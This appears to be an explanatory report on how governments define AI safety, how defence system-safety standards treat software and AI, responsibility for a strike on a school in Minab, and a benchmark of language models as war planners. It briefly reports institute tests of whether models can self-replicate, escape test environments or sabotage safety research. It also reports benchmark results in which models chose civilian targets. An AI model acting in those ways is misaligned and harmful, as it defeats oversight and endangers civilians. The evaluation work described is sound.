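Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under a Conservative government. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for the institute's first tests: dangerous uses, effects on society, the strength of safeguards and loss of control. Effects on society included psychological harm, privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and trust in institutions. On 14 February 2025, under a Labour government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich.

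The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had an even wider brief at first. Albergotti reported that its mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In May 2024, under President Biden, the US Department of Commerce published a strategic vision that based the institute's work on the principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June under President Trump, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

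The table compares the subjects that the governments named in these documents and in Kyle's letter to a parliamentary committee.

| Subject | Britain, November 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only cybercrime in general | Yes, with a new team | Not named |
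| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Explicitly excluded | Not named |
| Democracy | Yes | As something attackers might target | Only foreign influence through adversaries' models |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, in Kyle's letter | Not named |
| Models from rival countries | Not named | Models from anywhere | Yes, including hidden backdoors |

British ministers described the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle announced a renewed focus but also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. That claim contradicts his department's own list of the institute's priorities from 15 months earlier, which included bias.

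In practice he was closer to the truth. The institute's tests in May 2024 covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards. None of the roughly 25 posts on UK AISI's blog from before the renaming has "bias" in its title, and neither do any of the 70 or so since. One of the earlier posts is labelled "Human Influence", compared with four of the later ones, so the share hardly changed. Blog titles are an incomplete record because the institute keeps some of its work secret, but they suggest that it had given little visible attention to bias before the government removed the subject from its remit.

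"Security" in the name of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) means much more than protection against hackers. Since the renaming, AISI has tested whether models can copy themselves, escape from closed test environments or sabotage safety research. It has also worked on fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse and chatbots' tendency to flatter users. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers both a rise in success in its self-replication tests, from 5% to 60% in two years, and the growing use of AI to research political questions. AISI still lists human influence and the resilience of society among its research questions.

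Kyle told the committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. This division of labour works only if those programmes have enough money and influence.

The American change went further. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. The US Department of Commerce told the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which seems to leave little room for dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate. It also gave the centre two duties unrelated to preventing harm: assessing international competition in AI and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

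The centre's work has followed this list. In 2026 it evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with the British institute to test the cyber abilities of another, Kimi K3. It also started an initiative on standards for AI agents. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. More recently it published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models, so it has not ignored the behaviour of American systems.

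Observers disagreed about how much the American renaming meant. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Testing for weapons and cyberattacks did continue, as MacKenzie expected, but the rest of the remit changed as Carvao described. The body has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks as before, with "AI systems" changed to "SI systems".

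In the United States, there is a strong case that the definition changed for political reasons. It changed within five months of a change of president, and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave political reasons for it. People had also predicted the change. The worry about "woke AI" that Albergotti reported dates from March 2024. In February 2025 Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, told Axios he was concerned that people would treat safety as a censorship issue, and Lutnick did so four months later.

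Party politics explains the British case less well, because the Conservatives put discrimination on the list and Labour took it off. Kyle's stated reasons were national security, crime and public expectations. Britain may have wanted to please the new American administration, and both countries had just declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris, but no published document shows another motive. Not every government dropped the word "safety". Australia has an AI Safety Institute, with which the British institute agreed to cooperate in May 2026.

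### Safety as a boundary object

Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that the vagueness of the word "safety" is itself useful, whereas the explanations so far assume that each group wants its own definition to win. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term from the sociology of science for something that several communities share but each understands in its own way. (The term is unrelated to the system boundary in a safety analysis.) The communities agree on enough to work together without having to settle their remaining differences.

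Wang's main example is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It dealt with civil rights, job disruption, biological security and the monitoring of foreign actors who train large models, all under the heading of safe AI. A civil rights lawyer and a pathogen specialist could both support it, even if they rejected each other's definition of safety. The American government adopted export controls on advanced chips mostly to compete with China, but people who fear extinction from AI could also support them as a limit on dangerous AI.

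A shared word also lets people argue over its meaning while staying in the same discussion. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris applied the summit's term "existential" to a threat to one person rather than to humanity. She spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

This account explains why a vague word survives, but not why a particular group prefers a narrow or broad meaning. The evidence for it is also thin. Wang reads the executive order as a product of different communities, but a long list could equally come from officials who each added a paragraph without bargaining. Interviews with the drafters could show which happened. The same uncertainty applies to the Bletchley declaration, which both China and the United States signed. The breadth that John Tasioulas criticised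 may have allowed so many governments to sign.

A vague definition of safety stops being useful once somebody has to apply it. Wang compares SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which counts discrimination as a safety problem. A model could satisfy SB 1047 and still discriminate against job applicants, or follow the blueprint and still contribute to a disaster. Supporters of either text can call themselves advocates of AI safety, but a regulator who has to approve or reject such a model must choose between the two definitions.

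## How defence engineering defines safety

American weapons engineers have to apply a written definition of safety to missiles and warships. It comes from the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, which the department writes into contracts with its suppliers. Change 1, a September 2023 revision, added civilian harm. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version.

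### Mishap, hazard and acceptable risk

The central term is "mishap", an event that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens people, or damages equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. Risk means much the same as in Guide 51.

Because a mishap must be "unintentional", the analysis excludes a weapon's intended effects. An air-defence missile that destroys an attacking drone has not caused a mishap, but it would cause one if it ignited in its launcher without an order and landed on an apartment block. Braun and colleagues use an uncommanded launch of this kind as one of their examples.

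Acceptable risk is whatever risk the appropriate official is willing to accept without further measures. Guide 51 refers to the values of society instead of an official's decision. Safety itself is defined as freedom from conditions that can cause the listed harms, and no launcher with a live missile in it could meet that definition. Braun and colleagues note that this definition is absolute but that the procedures behind it work with tolerable risk. The definition of "system safety" gives the practical goal, which is to reach acceptable risk within the limits set by operational effectiveness, time and cost.

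### How far the standard covers the public

The foreword to the 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's system safety standard commits the department to protecting "personnel from accidental death". On its own, this phrase seems to cover only soldiers and employees. The previous edition, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), mentioned "private and public personnel" and public property.

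The binding text is broader than the foreword. The definition of a mishap does not restrict whose death counts, so a passer-by killed by a stray missile counts as much as a crew member. Analysts looking for hazards must also consider effects on the public as well as on personnel. For lesser injuries, the wording still suits employees better, because severity depends partly on lost work days. Read literally, it would put a schoolchild's broken arm in the lowest category.

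Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists what Change 1 added. The foreword now mentions reducing the risk of civilian harm. A new definition of civilian harm covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities. It also includes wider effects, such as the loss of essential services, "to the extent practicable". Programmes must also identify any civilian harm requirements that apply to their system and pass them on to suppliers. The department had called for this change in its action plan so that safety reviews would consider features such as a way to abort a missile after launch or a warhead with adjustable power.

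Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap or to the tables for rating risk. An accident that kills a neighbour of the base in peacetime was already a mishap, and it isn't "civilian harm" in the new sense because there are no hostilities. (Deaths from deliberate strikes on mistaken targets are a harder case, because the crew meant to fire.)

### Eight steps

The standard sets out eight steps, which for the missile would go roughly like this:

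1. Document the approach. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and which requirements apply, such as protection against stray radio energy.
2. Identify hazards. Analysts examine the hardware, the software, the crew's controls and the surroundings. They enter the uncommanded launch in a tracking system that the contractor and the government can both use.
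3. Assess the risk by rating severity and probability.
4. Identify ways to reduce it. As in Guide 51, design changes come first and instructions last. In between come protective devices and then warnings. A mechanical lock on the ignition circuit is therefore better than an alarm, and an alarm is better than a rule about where to stand.
5. Reduce the risk by choosing measures and putting them in place.
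6. Verify that the measures are there and validate that they work.
7. Accept the remaining risk. The right official has to do this before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it.
8. Manage the risk until disposal. If accident reports show that it is higher than engineers thought, an official has to accept it again.

The third step uses this table of severity. The worst entry that applies decides the category.

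| Severity | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible damage | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible damage | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness with lost work days | Moderate, reversible damage | $100,000 to $1 million |
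| Negligible | Injury or illness without lost work days | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

The table puts an accident that kills one person in the same top category as one that kills 300. A programme can adopt its own version of the table with the department's approval.

Probability has six levels. "Remote" means unlikely but possible during the life of one item, and "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Engineers may use "eliminated" only when the hazard no longer exists, and no amount of training or warning qualifies. The standard describes each level for a single item and for a whole fleet, which can give very different impressions. If each missile had a 1 in 100,000 chance of launching by itself during its life, and the army owned 2,000 of them, it should expect

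2,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.02

such launches, or about a 2% chance of one.

The two ratings together give the level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

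The uncommanded launch is catastrophic because it could kill someone. If analysts find that a stray current could ignite the motor and rate the probability as remote, the risk is serious. If a mechanical lock makes the launch improbable, the risk falls to medium, and it can't fall further unless engineers remove the hazard.

### Software that can fire the missile

The matrix requires a probability, but the Department of Defense concedes that engineers can't estimate one for a software function from past data, as they can for hardware. Instead, they assign the software to one of five categories based on how much control it has, then combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a criticality index. The index determines the minimum amount of analysis and testing. The table gives the index for mishaps that could kill.

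| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
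| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives a command that somebody else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without the code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who does not need to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls the hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | None |

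Suppose a computer tracks the target and prepares the launch, and an officer then closes a switch to fire the missile. If the switch physically completes the ignition circuit, and independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition, the software belongs in category 3 and has an index of 2. But if the switch only sends a message to the same computer, a software error could fire the missile without the officer closing the switch. The software would then belong in category 1 or 2, even though the procedure still assigns the decision to a human.

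Suppose that attacks come too fast for the officer, so the army lets the software fire by itself. The software is in category 1 if nothing could stop a wrong launch in time, and in category 2 if an independent safeguard could. The index is 1 in both cases, so the engineers now have to analyse the code as well. The safeguard does not reduce the required work when the mishap could kill.

Giving software the authority to fire also changes how the hazard must be defined. If an officer must act to fire, any launch without that action is uncommanded, but once the software has that authority, such a launch may be what the army wanted. The hazard then has to be something like a launch outside the conditions the commander set, for example during maintenance or in a closed sector of the sky.

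The index measures how much work the software needs and is not itself a level of risk. If the contractor leaves the work unfinished, the programme must record a high risk for index 1 or a serious risk for index 2. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal request for somebody to accept the risk.

### Who signs

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, names the people who may accept each level:

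- Low and medium: the programme manager.
- Serious: an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes.
- High: the chief acquisition official of the service, or of the whole department.

The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no later edition. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* explains that the department has introduced portfolio acquisition executives, who can move money and direct programmes. If they replace program executive officers, they will presumably also sign for serious risks, because the instruction assigns that responsibility by level of seniority.

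The programme manager, who is also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule, can therefore accept the risk from the missile with the mechanical lock alone, including the risk of killing people in the town. For a serious or high risk, a "user representative" must also formally agree. Once the system is in the field, this is a command that represents the forces using it. Before then, such as during a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The town's residents, whom Habli would include in the decision, have no representative.

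The department does take the signature seriously. According to Hales, a working group examined 31 outside standards as possible replacements and found one real candidate. The group rejected it for several reasons, including that it did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group then reviewed the department's own standard and found 62 gaps. They describe a new edition, 882F, as one possible outcome.

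### Three kinds of risk

The civilian definition of safety in Guide 51 fits weapons poorly because it counts injury and damage as harm even when they are intended. An engineer who applied it strictly would try to make a missile less destructive to its target, and the safest missile would be one that did nothing. MIL-STD-882E avoids this problem by counting only unintentional harm, but it then leaves out the reason for having the missile, which is that an undefended city may suffer much more harm.

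In August 2026, Braun and colleagues, who come from automotive engineering, proposed a single account of all this. They distinguish the harm a weapon does unintentionally, the harm it does on purpose, and the harm from the outside threat. The table below is a slightly simplified version of theirs for a ground-based air-defence system.

| Category | Civilian view | Military view | System deployed | System not deployed |
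|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm | A risk to reduce | A mishap, which safety engineers manage | Debris or an uncommanded launch may hurt civilians | Accidents remain possible in transport, storage and maintenance |
| Intended mission effects | Harm, on a strict reading | Not a safety risk; military decisions and the law of armed conflict govern it | The missile destroys its target | None |
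| External threats | A source of risk in the surroundings | A risk that the system changes | The threat shrinks, but the system may become a target and affect escalation | The threat remains in full |

Falling debris is hard to classify under the first row. When a missile hits a drone over a city, pieces fall to the ground even if the interception goes as planned. Braun and colleagues count the resulting injuries as unintended harm. It is less clear whether MIL-STD-882E covers them. The injuries are unintentional, which fits its definition of a mishap, but its definition of a hazard refers to an unplanned event, and the crew planned the interception. The standard explicitly includes planned events only when they damage the environment.

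The third category is the most useful addition because it lets a government compare deploying a system with doing without it, which a list of mishaps can't do. It is also the most troublesome. Braun and colleagues admit that these risks are extremely hard to calculate because they depend on what an adversary will do.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose debris and uncommanded launches would kill 0.01 people a year on average. An attack on the undefended city would kill 200 people, and the battery would save 150 of them. If p is the probability of an attack in a given year, the battery saves more people than it kills when

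150 × p > 0.01, so p > 1 in 15,000.

The battery is justified if p is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 1 in 20,000, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. If p is instead 1 in 100, the battery saves 1.5 people a year on average, and the benefit would still exceed the harm if the battery were 100 times as dangerous to its neighbours. A government that believed in a large enough threat could therefore justify almost any accident rate.

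The remedy is to compare designs as well as deployment with non-deployment. Suppose a better lock would cut unintended deaths from 0.01 to 0.001 a year but slow the crew down, so that the battery saved 148 people in an attack instead of 150. The lock is worth having when

2 × p < 0.009, so p < 0.0045,

or about 1 in 220 a year. Above that, the delay costs more lives than the lock saves. This is the conflict that Braun and colleagues describe between safety and performance, and they add that a missile has little mass and volume to spare for both. They also point out that developing such a system can take decades, so engineers may choose the lock in peacetime for a battery that will serve in a war. A lock that the crew can release during an alert would avoid much of the problem. A balance that only compared the whole battery with no battery would never have prompted anyone to look for it.

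Braun and colleagues weigh the benefit and the collateral damage within the same scenario, so they deny that their balance is a "risk subsidy", in which benefits in one place excuse unacceptable danger in another. This argument holds only partly for debris, since a battery that protects a ministry may drop debris on a suburb that nobody was attacking. It doesn't hold for an uncommanded launch in peacetime, because that scenario involves no attack and so no benefit to set against the deaths.

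The public would also find it hard to check the balance. Braun and colleagues want governments to explain it honestly but only partly, because full disclosure could help an attacker. That concern is fair, but the least certain number in the calculation could then also be the one outsiders can't examine. The three categories are a good way to organise a debate about a weapon, but they aren't yet a sound way to calculate how many accidents are tolerable. Unintended harm still needs its own limit, which does not rise with the threat.

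### The British standard

According to Braun and colleagues, Britain's Defence Standard 00-56, which applies the ALARP principle, is based partly on the government's duty to look after people in military service. Concern for personnel also appears in the American foreword.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same lock. Suppose it costs £2 million for a battery and would save 0.009 lives a year for 20 years. That is

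£2 million ÷ 0.18 ≈ £11 million for each death prevented.

A British engineer who wanted to leave out a safety measure would have to argue that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and a regulator might disagree. MIL-STD-882E also calls for the lowest acceptable level of risk, but "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", and it has no test of gross disproportion. An American programme manager could rate the risk as medium, cite the budget and sign to accept it. The British method is clearer about when engineers must keep reducing a risk, although the American method is clearer about who may accept it.

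### What AI components do to the method

The control categories suit AI fairly well because they depend on what the software can do, not on how it works inside. A neural network that can fire a missile belongs in category 1 or 2, just like conventional software with the same authority. The department also has a directive on autonomy in weapons. As DeLuca and Vega (2024) summarise it in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgement over the use of force, and the weapons must be rigorously tested.

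The categories are easier to misapply when the AI only advises. Suppose a network labels a radar contact as a missile or an airliner, and an officer decides whether to fire. A supplier could call this software influential, which gives it an index of 3. But if the officer has ten seconds and no other source of information, the label largely determines the decision. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and without them the software is closer to category 2, with an index of 1. Engineers therefore have to find out what other information the officer has, and how much time there is to examine it, before they accept that a human is in control.

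The work the standard requires is a bigger difficulty. Engineers must use analysis and testing to build confidence that software will perform as its requirements specify. They can specify exactly when a circuit may close, but not everything a hostile drone might look like in rain, at dusk or behind a decoy. For index 1, the standard also requires an analysis of the code, but a neural network's code reveals little about its decisions, which depend on its weights. Engineers must therefore rely mostly on testing, and the standard sets no failure rate for the tests to demonstrate, unlike the integrity levels in IEC 61508. The department has begun to fill this gap with separate guidance. The Defense Acquisition University lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing systems that contain AI.

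AI components may also change after an official has accepted their risk. The supporting documents describe a particular configuration, and the eighth step requires the programme to watch for changes in software, users and missions. Those checks are manageable for a launcher that gets new software every two years. If the supplier retrains the network every month to recognise new drones, somebody has to decide each time whether the risk has risen and needs a new signature. The network's performance can also get worse without any update, for instance if the enemy paints its drones differently. The programme would learn of this only if it kept measuring the network's errors in the field, where the crew may not know which contacts were hostile.

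Civilian engineers often deal with an uncertain machine by having it stop. The vegetable cutter brakes its blade, and a self-driving car can pull over. An air-defence computer could likewise lock its missiles whenever its network meets something unfamiliar, which would be an excellent safeguard in peacetime. During an attack, the same lock would leave the city undefended. With the invented numbers above, a lock that wrongly engaged in 5% of attacks would cost

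0.05 × 150 = 7.5 lives per attack

on average. An enemy who discovered what triggers the lock could make it engage far more often, by flying something odd-looking ahead of the real attack. Handing control back to the crew is a better fallback, provided they have time to act and still practise firing without the network. The engineers would have to test that handover as thoroughly as the network itself.

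## Who is responsible for harm to civilians

System safety engineers look for ways a missile might launch by accident. Civilians also die when a crew deliberately fires a working missile at a building that planners have misidentified. These deaths are unintended, but they result from an ordered attack. The deadliest recent example is an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Several sets of rules could prevent such deaths or determine who is responsible for them, and each covers a different part of the decision to fire.

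### The strike on the school in Minab

The strike took place on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children when the missiles hit. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but the authorities fenced it off and turned it into a school more than ten years ago.

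The New York Times (2026) reported that, by 11 March, American military investigators had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for a Tomahawk cruise missile strike on the school. It also reported that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. An American official later told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but this information never reached the people who develop targets.

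The Department of Defense has been slow to publish its final findings. They reached Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, in April, according to Egypt Independent. In May its commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that the department would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to Crust News (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). They were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, when O'Connor reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By comparison, in 2021 the department took less than a month to accept responsibility for killing ten civilians in Kabul.

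Published death counts range from about 150 to 180. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and gives 168 as its upper limit.

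The counts differ partly because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, and an Iranian official said that doctors could not identify about 40% of them at first. Iran also shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. Airwars does not accept a government's list without independent sources for each name, so its minimum count was earlier only 152. People still use the older figure of 168 despite the prosecutor's correction, perhaps because Iran made it a symbol. Iran's footballers wore the number on their jackets when they arrived at the World Cup.

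### What the software did

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should attack a target, from which direction and with which munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest and rank targets, and that it uses language models to summarise documents.

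Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people for the mistake. The base in Minab was probably on a list of fixed targets that the armed forces had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps them find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that software could have caught the error by comparing old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

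Reports from September give AI a larger role. Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who named flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this account, but its headline mentions only AI. Outlook India reported the same month, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

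These accounts are compatible. People made the wrong entry in the target list years earlier, and others may later have trusted software to do checks that analysts used to do. But no published evidence shows that Maven proposed the school as a target or mistook it for a barracks. Armed forces made similar mistakes before they had such software. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

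### What each set of rules examines

The table sets out the American and international rules that might apply to a deliberate strike on a mistaken target.

| Rules | What they examine | When | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety standard (MIL-STD-882E) | Whether equipment could hurt people unintentionally | From design to disposal | The official who accepts the remaining risk |
| Legal review of weapons | Whether a weapon is lawful in its normal use | Before the armed forces buy or field it | Military lawyers and the government they advise |
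| Directive on autonomous weapons (DoDD 3000.09) | Weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves | Before development and again before fielding | The senior officials who approve the weapon |
| Law of armed conflict | A particular attack | While people plan it and carry it out | Planners, commanders and the state |
| Instruction on civilian harm (DoDI 3000.17) | Harm to civilians from military operations, even lawful ones | Before, during and after an operation | Military commands and a senior civilian official |

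The system safety standard is of little use in the Minab case if the missiles worked. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the attackers aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. That finding means engineers have no stray missile to investigate, but it does not establish that the attackers knew the building was a school.

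A legal review of the missile would not have stopped the strike either. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Its lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can aim it at a military target. A Tomahawk passes easily because it flies accurately to the coordinates its crew enters, and the review does not cover whether those coordinates belong to a barracks or a school.

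The January 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many of these weapons. A cruise missile flying to a location that people chose in advance is not autonomous in this sense.

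The law of armed conflict does apply to the strike, and it has three main principles:

- Distinction: forces may attack only military targets. A school that no army is using is a civilian object.
- Proportionality: the civilian harm that an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

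Proportionality fails as a safeguard when planners have misidentified the target. If they believe a school is a barracks, they expect almost no civilian deaths, so almost any military advantage seems to justify the attack. The principle of precaution matters most here because it applies to how the planners identified the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

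It is harder to say whether anyone committed a crime. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, so a prosecutor would need to know who had which information and how carelessly they treated it. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission classed it as an indiscriminate attack. According to Crust News, it also said that the failure to update the targeting database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. A criminal court would apply a much higher standard than "reasonable grounds", and the failure to act on the analyst's discovery could reflect a failing organisation as easily as a guilty person.

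### Software that only advises

These rules only partly cover decision support systems. Maven does not fire weapons, so the directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it as long as people choose the targets. The 1977 treaty covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a lawyer could argue that targeting software is a means or method, but American policy concentrates on weapons. The system safety standard can cover advisory software, but it requires less analysis and testing when the operator is free to disregard the advice.

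Responsibility for harm to civilians therefore falls mainly under the law of armed conflict, which places it on the people who plan and order the attack. They may know little about how the software combined its data or how old the data were. The supplier and the intelligence agencies know more but do not order the attack. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap" (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). The gap is not complete, because a commander who approves hundreds of targets without time to examine them has made a choice about precautions.

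Speed makes the problem worse even if the software never makes an error of its own. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

strikes planned × share of targets wrongly listed × chance that reviewers miss the error.

Suppose that one target in 200 is wrongly listed and that reviewers miss one error in five. A day with 1,000 strikes then produces

1,000 × 1/200 × 1/5 = 1

mistaken strike on average. American forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, which at these invented rates would mean 13 mistakes. If haste made the reviewers miss two errors in five, it would mean 26. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an exceedingly small window in which to review the intelligence.

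Software could also reduce mistakes. It could warn a planner that an entry is ten years old, compare satellite images automatically or search public listings for schools. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, said in the same article that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. An AI tool that only copies existing work will repeat those errors faster. People can find out whether it helps only if someone checks the results of each strike.

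### A test of language models as military planners

Buyers could at least test how a model behaves before they connect it to a planning system. Drinkall built a benchmark for this purpose and used it to test the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In 90 simulations set in three regions of the world, the models acted for nations in a crisis and chose military actions over many turns.

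Two of his measures assess distinction by recording how often a model targets civilian objects and how often it targets dual-use ones, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The others assess tolerance for civilian harm, using a score for the civilian deaths an action would likely cause. The score is based on a value that military planners use for real strikes.

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times as many as Gemini 2.5, which averaged 0.90. An army that picks one model over another is therefore also choosing how much risk to civilians it accepts, perhaps without knowing it. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look more restrained.

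The benchmark cannot show how Maven or any other military system behaves. Drinkall tested public models, all now old, and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would act. He also does not claim that each situation had a correct answer. The models chose actions themselves, whereas a decision support system leaves the choice to an officer who may reject a bad suggestion. The results compare models only with each other, not with human planners under the same pressure.

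Drinkall's benchmark tests for a different failure from the one in Minab. It sorts targets into civilian and military ones in advance and measures whether a model attacks the civilian ones. The planners in Minab had a target list that classified a school as part of a base. A model could refuse to attack any civilian target in the benchmark and still recommend that school, because its data would describe a military building. To test for this failure, testers would need to plant false and outdated entries in the data and see whether the model, or the officer using it, detects them.

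### The civilian harm programme

American policy addresses harm to civilians through civilian harm mitigation. In August 2022 the Department of Defense published an action plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In December 2023 it issued the instruction DoDI 3000.17, which gives commands duties such as assessing reports of civilian harm and learning from them, even when an attack was lawful. Congress also required the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports commands with training and analysis.

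Several of the actions were relevant to mistaken targets. One objective, which included the 2023 change to the system safety standard, was to improve knowledge of civilians and civilian buildings near targets. Another dealt with target misidentification and biases in people's judgement. The Army reopened a school to train red teams, which in this setting are independent groups that challenge a plan's assumptions. A red team might have asked when someone last checked that the building in Minab belonged to the base.

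In May, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline. In February 2025, seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete according to the evaluation's main text, or six and five according to an appendix. By July 2025, the evaluators considered all 11 at risk.

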